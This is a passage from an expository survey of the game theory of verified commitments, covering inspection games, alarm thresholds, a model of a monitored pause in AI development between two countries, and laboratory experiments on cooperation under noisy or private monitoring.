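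For inspection to deter defection, the other side must also be willing to respond to a violation, as it is in the running example. In Chicken, where joint defection might bring −4, the other side does better to tolerate the violation and get −1. A party that knows this will defect even if detection is certain.

Inspection can also help parties that feel no temptation to defect. In the assurance game, a party loses 1 if it holds back alone, so it must be 50% sure that its rival will hold back too. If inspection has a one in three chance of exposing a defection early enough to avoid that loss, the average loss falls to 0.67, and the party needs to be only 40% sure.

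### Why an inspector gains by announcing its plan

Inspectors have their own incentives, which game theorists study in inspection games. Suppose party B can inspect party A for a fee of 0.1. If A has defected, an inspection always uncovers it, and B then stops holding back. Each cell gives B's payoff first.

| | A complies | A defects |
|---|---|---|
| **B inspects** | 1.9, 2 | −0.1, 0 |
| **B does not inspect** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |

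If A were certain to comply, B would skip the inspection to save the fee, and if B never inspected, A would defect. In the only equilibrium, both therefore choose at random. B inspects a third of the time, which leaves A indifferent between complying and defecting, and A defects 10% of the time, which leaves B indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. A's average payoff is 2 and B's is 1.7.

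A heavier penalty does not reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If F falls to −3, B needs to inspect only a sixth of the time, but A still defects 10% of the time, because A's defection rate depends on B's payoffs.

B does better by committing in advance to inspect a third of the time, or very slightly more. A then always complies, and B's average rises to 1.97. Michael Maschler studied this advantage in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes how an inspector could make the commitment believable by letting a roulette wheel, or another device with verifiable odds, decide each time whether to inspect. Without such a device, B would expect A to comply and would save money by secretly skipping inspections, so A would have no reason to believe the announcement.

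Ticket inspection on public transport has a similar structure. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that inspectors should check a passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, which is 5% for a fare of 3 and a fine of 60. In equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that Munich's rate of checks roughly fitted the formula. He thought one reason for the shortfall was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked, so the checks were not really random.

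Limited resources create another weakness. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side can count the inspections, so under an announced plan it complies while any remain and cheats once they have run out. The next table applies von Stengel's formulas to ten events, using the running payoffs and assuming that F = 0 and that the party wants to cheat once.

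| Inspections available | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of inspecting the first event** | 8% | 22% | 31% | 33% |
| **Chance that the party eventually cheats** | 75% | 33% | 7% | 0.5% |

If the inspector had unlimited inspections, a one in three chance of inspection would deter cheating at every event, and ten events would take 3.3 inspections on average. But a fixed budget of three inspections fails a third of the time, and making failure unlikely takes about twice as many. The inspector can follow the best plan without knowing what cheating it has missed. Von Stengel proves that this remains true when the other side can cheat several times for different rewards, as in a series of thefts of nuclear material that together would be enough for a bomb.

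*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that an inspector watching two parties should spread its effort over both if each additional unit of effort improves detection less than the one before. If each additional unit improves detection more than the one before, the inspector should concentrate on one party chosen at random.

### Where to set the alarm

Real evidence is often ambiguous. An inspector takes a measurement and raises an alarm if it differs enough from what the other side declared. As with the warning systems in Schelling's model, a lower threshold catches more violations but produces more false alarms. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this as an extension of ordinary statistical testing in which a party planning to cheat takes the test into account. Dresher likewise warned that someone may tamper with the population that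 inspectors sample.

False alarms harm both sides, if only because they have to be investigated. Avenhaus shows that full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium if the inspector decides each time whether to inspect. An inspector who was sure of compliance would stay away, because an inspection could produce nothing except a false alarm. In his solution, the inspector promises always to inspect and announces the alarm threshold in advance. The best threshold produces as few false alarms as possible while still making compliance worthwhile.

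Suppose measurement errors follow a normal distribution and a false alarm lowers an innocent party's payoff by 0.5 before an investigation clears it. The best threshold then gives the following rates.

| How far a violation shifts the measurement | F | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 0 | 33% | 0.8% |
| One standard deviation | 0 | 35% | 8% |
| One standard deviation | −3 | 17% | 2.5% |

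Halving a measurement's sensitivity produces about ten times as many false alarms. A heavier penalty removes most of them because the inspector can then tolerate more missed violations, but it also makes a mistaken verdict more harmful.

*Inspector Leadership* notes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. If 95% comply, about four out of five alarms in the second row are false. An inspector who sets the threshold correctly will therefore mostly accuse innocent parties. A government that receives an alarm may then hesitate to retaliate, which weakens the deterrent unless further investigation can quickly establish what happened.

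The right threshold also depends on who the other side might be. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, distinguishes compliers, violators and "deterrables", who comply only if they fear detection, and derives the conditions under which it is best not to verify. The threat of detection changes only what deterrables do. When the partner is almost certainly a complier, verification mainly produces false alarms.

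The timing of inspections also affects the penalty needed to deter violations. Avenhaus considers a violation whose profit grows the longer it goes undetected, with a thorough inspection at the end of each year that is sure to find it. Without an earlier inspection, the penalty must be at least a full year's profit. One flawless inspection halfway through the year reduces the minimum to half a year's profit. If the extra inspection misses half of all violations, the minimum rises to two-thirds of a year's profit, and the best time for that inspection becomes the end of the fourth month.

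Some violations allow no such trade-off because discovering them late is useless. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the critical time. The most detailed application to AI depends on such a limit.

### A pause in AI development

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause development of the most advanced AI. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. Either could continue in secret, and the other would restart its programme if it found out in time.

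Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at a further 4. If neither has sole control, each expects half of that 4. Continuing development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe would wipe out the value of both survival and control. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if only one continues and 40% if both continue.

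| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Continues alone (T) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (R) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both continue (P) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses alone (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both show restraint, but a country that cheats undetected gets 3.2. A country that detects cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. A cheater caught in time also gets 1.0. Under the basic test, deterring cheating therefore requires a detection probability of at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

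Detection must come within the response window, the time before an answer no longer helps. In the model, evidence of cheating turns up at random at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and this reaches 32% when

m ≥ 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, the monitoring rate m must be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months.

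The upper bound on m is 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and the agreement is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 to each, so neither will accept a higher m. Both bounds can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

The window shrinks during the pause. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to absorb as the gap closes. The pause freezes both countries' capabilities, but their computing power still doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster.

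| Month of the pause | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response window (months)** | 12.0 | 10.25 | 8.61 | 7.10 | 5.74 |
| **Monitoring needed (findings a month)** | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.067 |
| **Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring** | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth, and the countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0. Gan compares this result with a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause.

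Monitoring that just meets the 32% requirement leaves a cheater with a 68% chance of success. It deters cheating only because those odds make cheating not worthwhile for a country with exactly these payoffs. If continuing alone were worth 4 instead of 3.2, deterrence would need a 50% chance of detection, and the monitoring would be slightly too expensive even at the start. A government that wanted protection whatever its rival's motives might demand that no more than 10% of attempts succeed. That would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

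In the base case, the agreement lasts until month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when too little time remains for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart. If both countries instead agree to do the same safety research, and can verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement altogether. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

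Agreement is harder between countries with more similar capabilities. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, so at the baseline cost the two could never agree. If they are equally advanced, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes a year of full-speed progress, the limit is month 12.4, and if it takes six months, no agreement is possible.

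A more dangerous race does not always make agreement easier. In Gan's separate simulation of AI development, an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than resume racing, so it could not deter cheating however good its monitoring was. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat to resume racing becomes credible after 6.1 months. With monitoring at its baseline cost, an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

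These dates depend on illustrative inputs. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. Every finding in the model is true and public, so false alarms cannot occur. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the same simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would lose its lead for a time but still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, so the follower's cheating would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

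Even when every condition holds, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The shrinking window is the more robust part of the result, since it requires only that computing power grows during the pause while monitoring doesn't get cheaper and the agreement doesn't become more valuable.

### When openness is dangerous

Gan measures the cost of monitoring in resources. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider inspection budgets typically negligible compared with the cost of arms races and wars, and see the real drawback of monitoring as what the inspectors learn.

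A state can show that it is complying by giving its rival enough access to its territory. With enough monitoring, the rival would notice cheating immediately and respond, so neither side would need to trust the other. This calls into question the usual explanation that states arm because they cannot tell whether others are cheating, and it makes it puzzling that states so seldom make agreements to limit arms.

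Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. They may recruit informants or discover that the host's army is weaker than it seemed. After the Gulf War, for example, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. An agreement has to give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to attack.

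Suppose that an inspection regime detects violations with probability d, and that the inspecting side's payoff is 2 from keeping the agreement and 1 + 2d from attacking, because the same access helps it choose targets. It will refrain from attacking only if d is at most 1/2, while deterring violations requires d to be at least 1/3, so an agreement is possible if d is between 1/3 and 1/2. If access is more revealing and the payoff from attacking is 1 + 4d, d can be at most 1/4, which is too low to deter violations. A harsher penalty of F = −3 would make an agreement possible again, because deterrence would then require d to be only 1/6.

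The two sides can sometimes do without inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state may keep its territory closed while its rival uses spies and satellites to confirm that it is not arming. A closed agreement works if the state stands to lose enough when its rival discovers that it has cheated. The rival can either detect the programme while it is under way or see the finished weapons. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, and spies have a 20% chance of noticing one that has not yet succeeded, the rival has a 28% chance of discovering the cheating in each period. But when the weapons would greatly improve the state's position in a war, discovering them after completion may be too late.

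The same dilemma arises whenever proving compliance means revealing valuable secrets. Its severity depends on whether inspectors can learn what they need without also learning something they could exploit. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, conditional disclosure avoids the problem by binding the inspecting side before it learns anything, but the states Coe and Vaynman describe have no way to do this.

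### Conflicts that information cannot settle

Some agreements fail even though the parties know everything about each other. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that this can happen when the balance of power shifts by a large amount and quickly.

In a simple example, two states share a territory that yields 1 a year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10 today, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. State A has an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30% chance from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, to A. If A waits, it can get at most this year's entire yield of 1. From next year, B needs to offer only what A could then gain by fighting, which is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. That is worth 2.16 today, so waiting is worth at most 3.16 and A attacks now.

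Both states would prefer a peaceful division that gave A 6.5 and B 3.5 to a war this year, from which B can expect only 1.6. B would promise this division, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. The concessions B could make this year would be enough to keep the peace if A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 78%, but not if it were going to fall below 75%.

Inspection helps in such a case only if the shift comes from something a party could verifiably refrain from doing, such as building missiles. If B is simply growing faster, there is no violation to detect. Powell finds the same mechanism in wars that begin because striking first is an advantage, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights. Gan's clock is related, but in it the visible gap between the countries stays the same while the capacity for a secret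 breakout grows.

Better information can even bring a conflict closer. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the British became increasingly confident that they faced an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy. Powell argues that uncertainty about what Hitler wanted was not the reason Britain went to war in 1939.

The parties also have to agree on terms before there is anything to verify. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into a bargaining phase, in which states choose one of many possible agreements, and an enforcement phase that resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A long future makes enforcement easier, but it also gives each party a reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer.

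For example, an agreement on equal terms might bring each party 2 per period, while better terms would bring one of them 2.5. Until they agree, both get 0. A party that expects the other to give in after n periods gains by holding out if 2.5 × δⁿ is greater than 2. It would not wait one period with a δ of 0.5, but it would wait up to two periods with a δ of 0.9 and up to 22 with a δ of 0.99. If both parties reason this way, neither gives in and both keep getting 0 while they wait.

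Fearon suggests that this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than theories that treat cooperation purely as an enforcement problem. His argument gives reason to be less optimistic about patient parties than the folk theorem implies. It also applies to verification, because the parties must bargain over who inspects what and how often, and those terms rarely affect them equally.

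### Observing capability and observing compliance

Parties may learn how capable a rival is without learning whether it is holding back. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) ask when knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes a technology race more dangerous. Gan notes that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compare safety choices under different information about national capabilities, mainly to find how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is.

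Inspection can strengthen or weaken the incentive to cut corners on safety. In a simple example, two developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each can be careful or cut corners at a loss of 0.3. If they are level, cutting corners raises a developer's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever its rival does. If one is far ahead, it wins whether or not either developer cuts corners.

Two developers that know they are level both cut corners, because the gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. If they know they are far apart, both are careful. If they don't know how close they are, they cut corners only when they think the chance of being level is above 60%.

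| Chance that the developers are level | Corners cut if capabilities are secret | Corners cut if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | In 40% of races |
| 80% | Always | In 80% of races |

Publishing capabilities makes the race safer when one developer is far ahead, because it removes the reason to hurry. When the two are close, it confirms that reason and makes the race more dangerous.

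Observing compliance can deter developers from cutting corners. When the developers are equally capable, they are in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 0.7, R = 0.5 and P = 0.2. If a developer that discovers its rival cutting corners can respond in time by doing the same, a detection probability of (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.2), or 40%, is enough to keep both careful. An inspector who revealed only whether each developer was taking precautions would avoid the harm that publishing capabilities does in the first row. In practice, someone who checks a developer's precautions may also see how advanced its work is, which is another form of Coe and Vaynman's dilemma.

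### What a verified commitment must provide

A verified commitment gives a party that is tempted to cheat a reason to hold back only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Detection: the chance of discovering a violation is at least (T − R)/(T − F), even for the highest T the party is likely to have.
- Attribution: the evidence shows which party is responsible, so that the others can respond without punishing everyone.
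- Timely response: the others can act before the response window closes.
- Credible penalty: those who must impose the penalty do better by imposing it than by letting the violation pass.
- Affordable cost: monitoring and false alarms together cost each party less than it gains from the agreement.
- Tolerable exposure: what inspectors learn does not make it more profitable to exploit the inspected party than to keep the agreement.

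## What laboratory experiments show

An experimenter can set the payoffs, the chance of another round and the accuracy of what each party sees, all of which are hard to measure in a real cartel or treaty. In a typical experiment, students on networked computers play a prisoner's dilemma for money with an anonymous partner. After each round, the computer ends the game with a fixed probability to imitate a relationship with no known end, so the chance of another round serves as δ. When the game ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts another.

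### Restraint when players can see everything

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 papers in which players saw each other's choices perfectly. They used these data to estimate how often players hold back in the first round of a game with payoffs equivalent to those in the running example (T = 3, R = 2, P = 0, S = −1).

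| Chance of another round (δ) | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restraint in a player's first game** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh game** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth game** | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| **Trust needed** | restraint never pays | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Beginners hardly respond to the prospect of future rounds. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases the rate of restraint by about 13 percentage points in the first game and 61 in the fifteenth.

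Restraint can be an equilibrium in the running example if δ is at least 1/3. Across all the experiments, 14% of players held back at the start of their seventh game when restraint could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did so when it could. Many players therefore defect even where mutual restraint would be stable.

Much of the remaining variation comes from doubt about the rival, measured in the last row of the table. This doubt matters because repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. If a party thinks its rival either follows the grim-trigger rule or always defects, then with the running payoffs, holding back is worthwhile when the party gives grim trigger a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2δ).

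The payoff from holding back alone (S) matters for the same reason, although it does not appear in the condition for an equilibrium. In one experiment with a δ of 0.75, a player who held back alone lost eight times what joint restraint would have brought. The trust needed was 80%, and almost nobody held back. In another experiment, with a δ of 0.875 and a much smaller loss, the trust needed was 5%, and 86% held back. Even when the trust needed was 50% or less, only 56% of players on average held back at the start of their seventh game.

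Players also learn from the people they happen to meet. A player whose previous partner began by holding back was 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game that way, even though the new partner was usually someone else. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore develop different habits if they start close to the level of trust that restraint requires.

Self-interest seems to explain most of the restraint in these games. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no reliable link between restraint and altruism, gender, patience or attitudes to risk in games where restraint was an equilibrium. In one experiment they review, players could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last, and they defected more often if it was. Most players' behaviour fits one of three simple rules: always defect, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat, which starts with restraint and then copies the partner's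 last move.

### Errors that both players see

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested whether restraint declines as a shared signal gets less accurate. They had 240 undergraduates play a repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9. In each round, players earned 25 points each if both held back and 16 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player 15. After each round, both players saw the same number, to which the computer had added a random error of varying size. The number averaged 20 if both had held back, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had.

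The next table shows what share of the possible gain from restraint the players achieved, where 0 is the payoff if both always defect and 1 is the payoff if both always show restraint. The middle column gives the largest share that two players following the same rule could achieve in equilibrium.

| Standard deviation of the error | Best in theory | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect monitoring) | 1 | 0.85 |
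| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round | 0 | 0.42 |

Noise reduced the gain from restraint, but by less than the theory predicts. Players with good information fell short of the theoretical best, while players with poor information exceeded it. With an error of 14.1, players did not do significantly better than those who met a new partner every round, so their result does not show that such a weak signal can sustain restraint. Some people hold back even in single encounters, especially when defecting gains them as little as it did here. With an error of 5.7, however, players did much better than in single encounters, so the signal was still of some use to them, even though in most rounds its error was larger than the effect of a defection.

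Most participants held back if the latest number was above some cutoff and defected if it was below. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, price wars last a fixed length of time.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied errors in the actions themselves. They recruited 384 people at Harvard and set δ at 7/8. In most of their games, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Both players saw the resulting moves, but neither could tell whether the other had intended them. Restraint cost a player 2 and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

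With a benefit of 3, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and players chose restraint 32% of the time in their last four games. With the larger benefits, restraint is possible in equilibrium, and they chose it 49% to 61% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate while keeping the benefit at 8.

| Chance that a choice is reversed | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choices of restraint, all rounds** | 78% | 82% | 59% |
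| **Restraint straight after a partner's first defection** | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| **Return to restraint after punishing** | 19% | 47% | 32% |

An error rate of 1/16 did no measurable harm, because players became slower to punish and readier to forgive. This made sense because, at an error rate of 1/8, at least one apparent defection occurs in 23% of rounds even if both players always intend to cooperate, so two grim-trigger players would permanently stop cooperating after about four rounds. Many participants said afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to error. The common rules were to punish only after two or three defections in a row.

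Lenient strategies earned good payoffs where restraint was an equilibrium, but they can be exploited. Someone who waits for two defections in a row before punishing will never punish a player who alternates between defection and restraint, unless an error occurs. Few players seem to have taken advantage of this. About 14% to 23% always defected in these treatments, although that strategy earned little against so many conditional cooperators. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists Camerer and colleagues' 2016 replication of this experiment as successful.

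Two other experiments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey give players less information. In one, by Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti, partners learn only whether their joint project has succeeded. Many cooperate at the start, but far fewer pairs still do at the end, as one would expect if failures set off punishments. The experiment also tested a theoretical worry that harsh punishments won't last, because two parties who are punishing each other would both rather agree to start afresh. If players allowed for this, they should settle for a moderate level of effort that mild punishments can sustain. They rarely did, and mostly chose either full effort or none.

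In the other experiment, by Rojas, sellers knew their own profits but could not always tell whether a bad result came from weak demand or a rival's high output. Between 24% and 34% of their choices showed restraint, compared with 21% to 45% when they were told the state of demand and could work out what their rival had done. Because there was little restraint even when sellers had this information, the experiment is a weak test of whether noise reduces it.

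Information can also arrive too often. In an earlier experiment, the median rate of cooperation reached 90% when players could see each other's choices and adjust almost continuously, but was close to zero when they could adjust only once. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo repeated the comparison with sellers who saw only a noisy price, varying how long they had to wait before changing their output, and the advantage of reacting quickly disappeared. This agrees with the theoretical finding that parties who respond to every short stretch of noisy evidence punish too often, though it falls short of the complete breakdown the theory predicts at the extreme.

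### When each player sees something different

In theory, restraint is hardest to sustain when signals are private. In the two-period example discussed earlier, no strict equilibrium could begin with restraint, however accurate the signals were. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) tested this in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, with 206 participants at New York University, a δ of 0.9 and the same average payoffs throughout.

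Under perfect monitoring, players saw each other's choices. In the other two treatments, each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals, while under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about their partner. The table covers the last four games, except the final two rows, which use either more of the data or estimates.

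| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restraint in the first round** | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| **Restraint in all rounds** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| **Restraint by a player who held back and saw a bad signal** | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| **Players whose strategy forgives a first bad signal** | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Restraint was as common under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring. First-round restraint was also 26 percentage points above the rate predicted from past experiments for a single encounter with these payoffs, so the players' natural kindness cannot explain all of it.

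A likely reason is that real players are unsure of each other, whereas the theoretical argument assumes a party is certain its rival has held back. In the experiment, 39% of players defected in the first round under private monitoring. With a 10% error rate, a bad signal after that round reflected a real defection about 85% of the time, so it made sense to act on it. Aoyagi and colleagues note that a population in which some people use grim trigger and others always defect can replace the random choices that equilibrium requires. A little real doubt restored commitment in Bagwell's game in the same way, and may help explain why Huck and Müller's experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

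As a game goes on, players who always defect become easier to identify, and a single bad signal from a partner with a good record becomes more likely to be an error. The players' strategies were consistent with this. About a fifth of those under private monitoring seem to have kept a running score that rose with each good signal and fell with each bad one, and they cooperated as long as the score was not negative. Another tenth waited for three bad signals in a row and then defected for good. In the 2019 published version of their paper, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such adjustments reduce the damage noise does.

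Players reacted most strongly to signals when they could be surest of what their partner had done, contrary to what the belief-free strategies require. In the simplest version, which looks back only one round, a player should react more strongly to a noisy signal than to an accurate one, since a noisy signal needs a bigger response to deter defection. Restraint should be 29 percentage points more common after a good signal than after a bad one under perfect monitoring, and 37 points more common in the noisy treatments. The actual differences were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public monitoring and 30 under private monitoring.

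Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that players like simple rules, care about efficiency and respond to intentions, but say that a full explanation would need a new theory.

Private monitoring did little harm in this experiment partly because the conditions were favourable. The signals were 90% accurate, and under perfect monitoring these payoffs would have required a trust of only 4%. Matsushima and Toyama ran a similar experiment with even more favourable payoffs and two levels of accuracy. Players held back in the first round 78% of the time when signals were 90% accurate and 44% of the time when they were 60% accurate. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate that 43% would have held back in single encounters, so the less accurate signals apparently supported no additional restraint.

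In a much smaller experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, with 16 participants, the computer occasionally replaced players' payoffs with what they would have received for holding back while their rival did not. Players held back 68% of the time if they were told afterwards about the replacements, and 21% if they were not. Telling parties which alarms were false, even afterwards, can evidently make them much more likely to hold back.

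### Knowing whom to blame in a group

Restraint breaks down more easily when partners change. Duffy and Ochs put players in groups of six or fourteen and paired them anonymously and at random each round, with a δ of 0.9. Restraint soon fell to about the level expected in single encounters, even though the threat of defection spreading through the group should in theory have deterred everyone from defecting. Players with fixed partners sustained restraint.

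Camera and Casari found more restraint in groups of four, with payoffs that made it easier, and varied what members could see. Restraint did not increase significantly when players saw everything that happened in the group without names, but it did when names were added. With names shown, 96% of players held back in the second round if they met the same partner again and that partner had held back, compared with 40% if the partner had defected. When they met a new partner, 89% held back if that partner had held back with someone else, and 62% if the partner had defected. Players therefore also punished defection against others, though less severely than defection against themselves. These results support the theoretical claim that a group needs to know who defected, and gains much less from knowing how many did.

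Players can respond to a defector without defecting themselves. In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter increases the total and shares it equally. Contributing benefits the group but costs the contributor money. In a well-known version by Fehr and Gächter, members can also pay to reduce the earnings of anyone who gave too little. When members have accurate information about each other's contributions, this option raises contributions. In long games, it also raises earnings, even after subtracting the cost of punishment.

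Those benefits depend on knowing who contributed. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, found that people continue to punish when their information about contributions is unreliable, and that punishment is then much less effective. One possible reason is that punishment often falls on people who contributed. For example, if nine in ten members contribute, and one in ten contributions is wrongly recorded as a failure to contribute, 47% of the apparent free-riders are innocent. Punishing them costs money and shows them that contributing does not protect them from punishment.

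Ambrus and Greiner reported in 2012 that the effect of more severe punishment depends on the quality of information about contributions. When contributions were clearly visible, more severe punishment led to higher net earnings. When records were imperfect, groups with an ordinary punishment option had lower net earnings than groups with none, even in the long run. Groups with a severe option did about as well as groups with none, because the extra contributions just covered the losses from punishing.

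Harsh penalties may also be a poor substitute for detection, although in the inspection formula a harsh enough penalty can make up for a small chance of being caught. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe ran an experiment in which one player could take money from another and a third decided whether to punish. Potential takers responded strongly to the probability of punishment, but not to its size. The third players punished more readily when the evidence was better, whatever the harm done or the penalty. Sousa (2010) likewise found that rarely enforced sanctions failed to promote contributions.

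This is a reason to be cautious about designs that combine rare inspections with severe penalties, though it applies less clearly to governments and companies, which can employ people to calculate expected losses.

Giving a central body the power to punish is one way to prevent retaliation against the wrong party. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between groups with different arrangements for punishment. The appeal of a central authority depended jointly on how well members could observe each other and whether the authority avoided punishing contributors. Parties may thus be willing to give up control over enforcement, but an authority with a reputation for false accusations would put them off.

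### Pledges and conditional offers

The experiments so far deal with how players act after seeing one another's conduct. In 2016, Barrett and Dannenberg studied pledge and review, the approach used in the Paris climate agreement, in which parties announce their own contributions and then review each other's efforts. Players proposed a common target and made individual pledges, and could then contribute money to reduce the risk of a loss for the whole group. Adding a review raised targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions.

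The basic theory would predict this, since the review carried no material penalty for falling short. Anyone who judged the process by its pledges would have thought it had succeeded.

Conditional offers change the incentives more directly. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) tested a rule that lets each player offer to contribute on the condition that enough others do. The rule then carries out as many offers as their conditions allow. Players contributed more than they did in an ordinary public-goods game, where each decides alone.

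In the five-party example from the first section, suppose each party offers to hold back only if all five do. Each then gets 2, and a party that withdraws its offer gets 0, because its withdrawal cancels the others. If the offers require only three participants, a party that withdraws from a group of five gets 3, since the other four are still bound. Requiring fewer participants makes an agreement more likely to start, but also makes it easier to stay out.

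In these experiments, the computer carries out the offers, so nobody can promise and then cheat. The results show that people will use a binding conditional commitment if they have one, but not whether a treaty or a company's pledge can be made equally binding.

### How far the results carry

The most obvious difference between the laboratory and the world outside is repetition. Experienced players respond much more strongly to incentives than beginners do, but governments cannot practise on a series of arms races first. The results for first games may be a better guide to a new kind of agreement, and in those games the prospect of future rounds affects players' choices far less. However, governments have advisers and months to prepare, while the average decision in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues took 1.3 seconds.

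Most participants were students playing for small sums. Those in the comparison of perfect, public and private monitoring earned about $33 on average, and none lost money. In one version of the game with changing partners, university staff held back less often than students. A leader deciding for an organisation also has to satisfy colleagues and voters, which could make either defection or forgiveness harder.

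Players usually know exactly how often signals are wrong, and in many designs each error occurs independently. Outside the laboratory, errors are often correlated. If an error always affected both parties' signals at once, two parties that had both held back would always get matching signals, so one good signal and one bad one would prove that one of them had defected. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed a repeated game with public signals to measure how well people can use the information in such correlations. In one of their treatments, the correlation makes full restraint possible in equilibrium.

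The payoffs are also known and stay the same from round to round. A player who has been exploited loses a few points and can retaliate in the next round. No one can run a secret programme for several rounds and emerge with an advantage that makes retaliation useless. Leniency succeeded under those conditions. If waiting for a second or third bad signal left no time to respond, a lenient party could lose everything the agreement was meant to protect.

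## Records of cartels and production quotas

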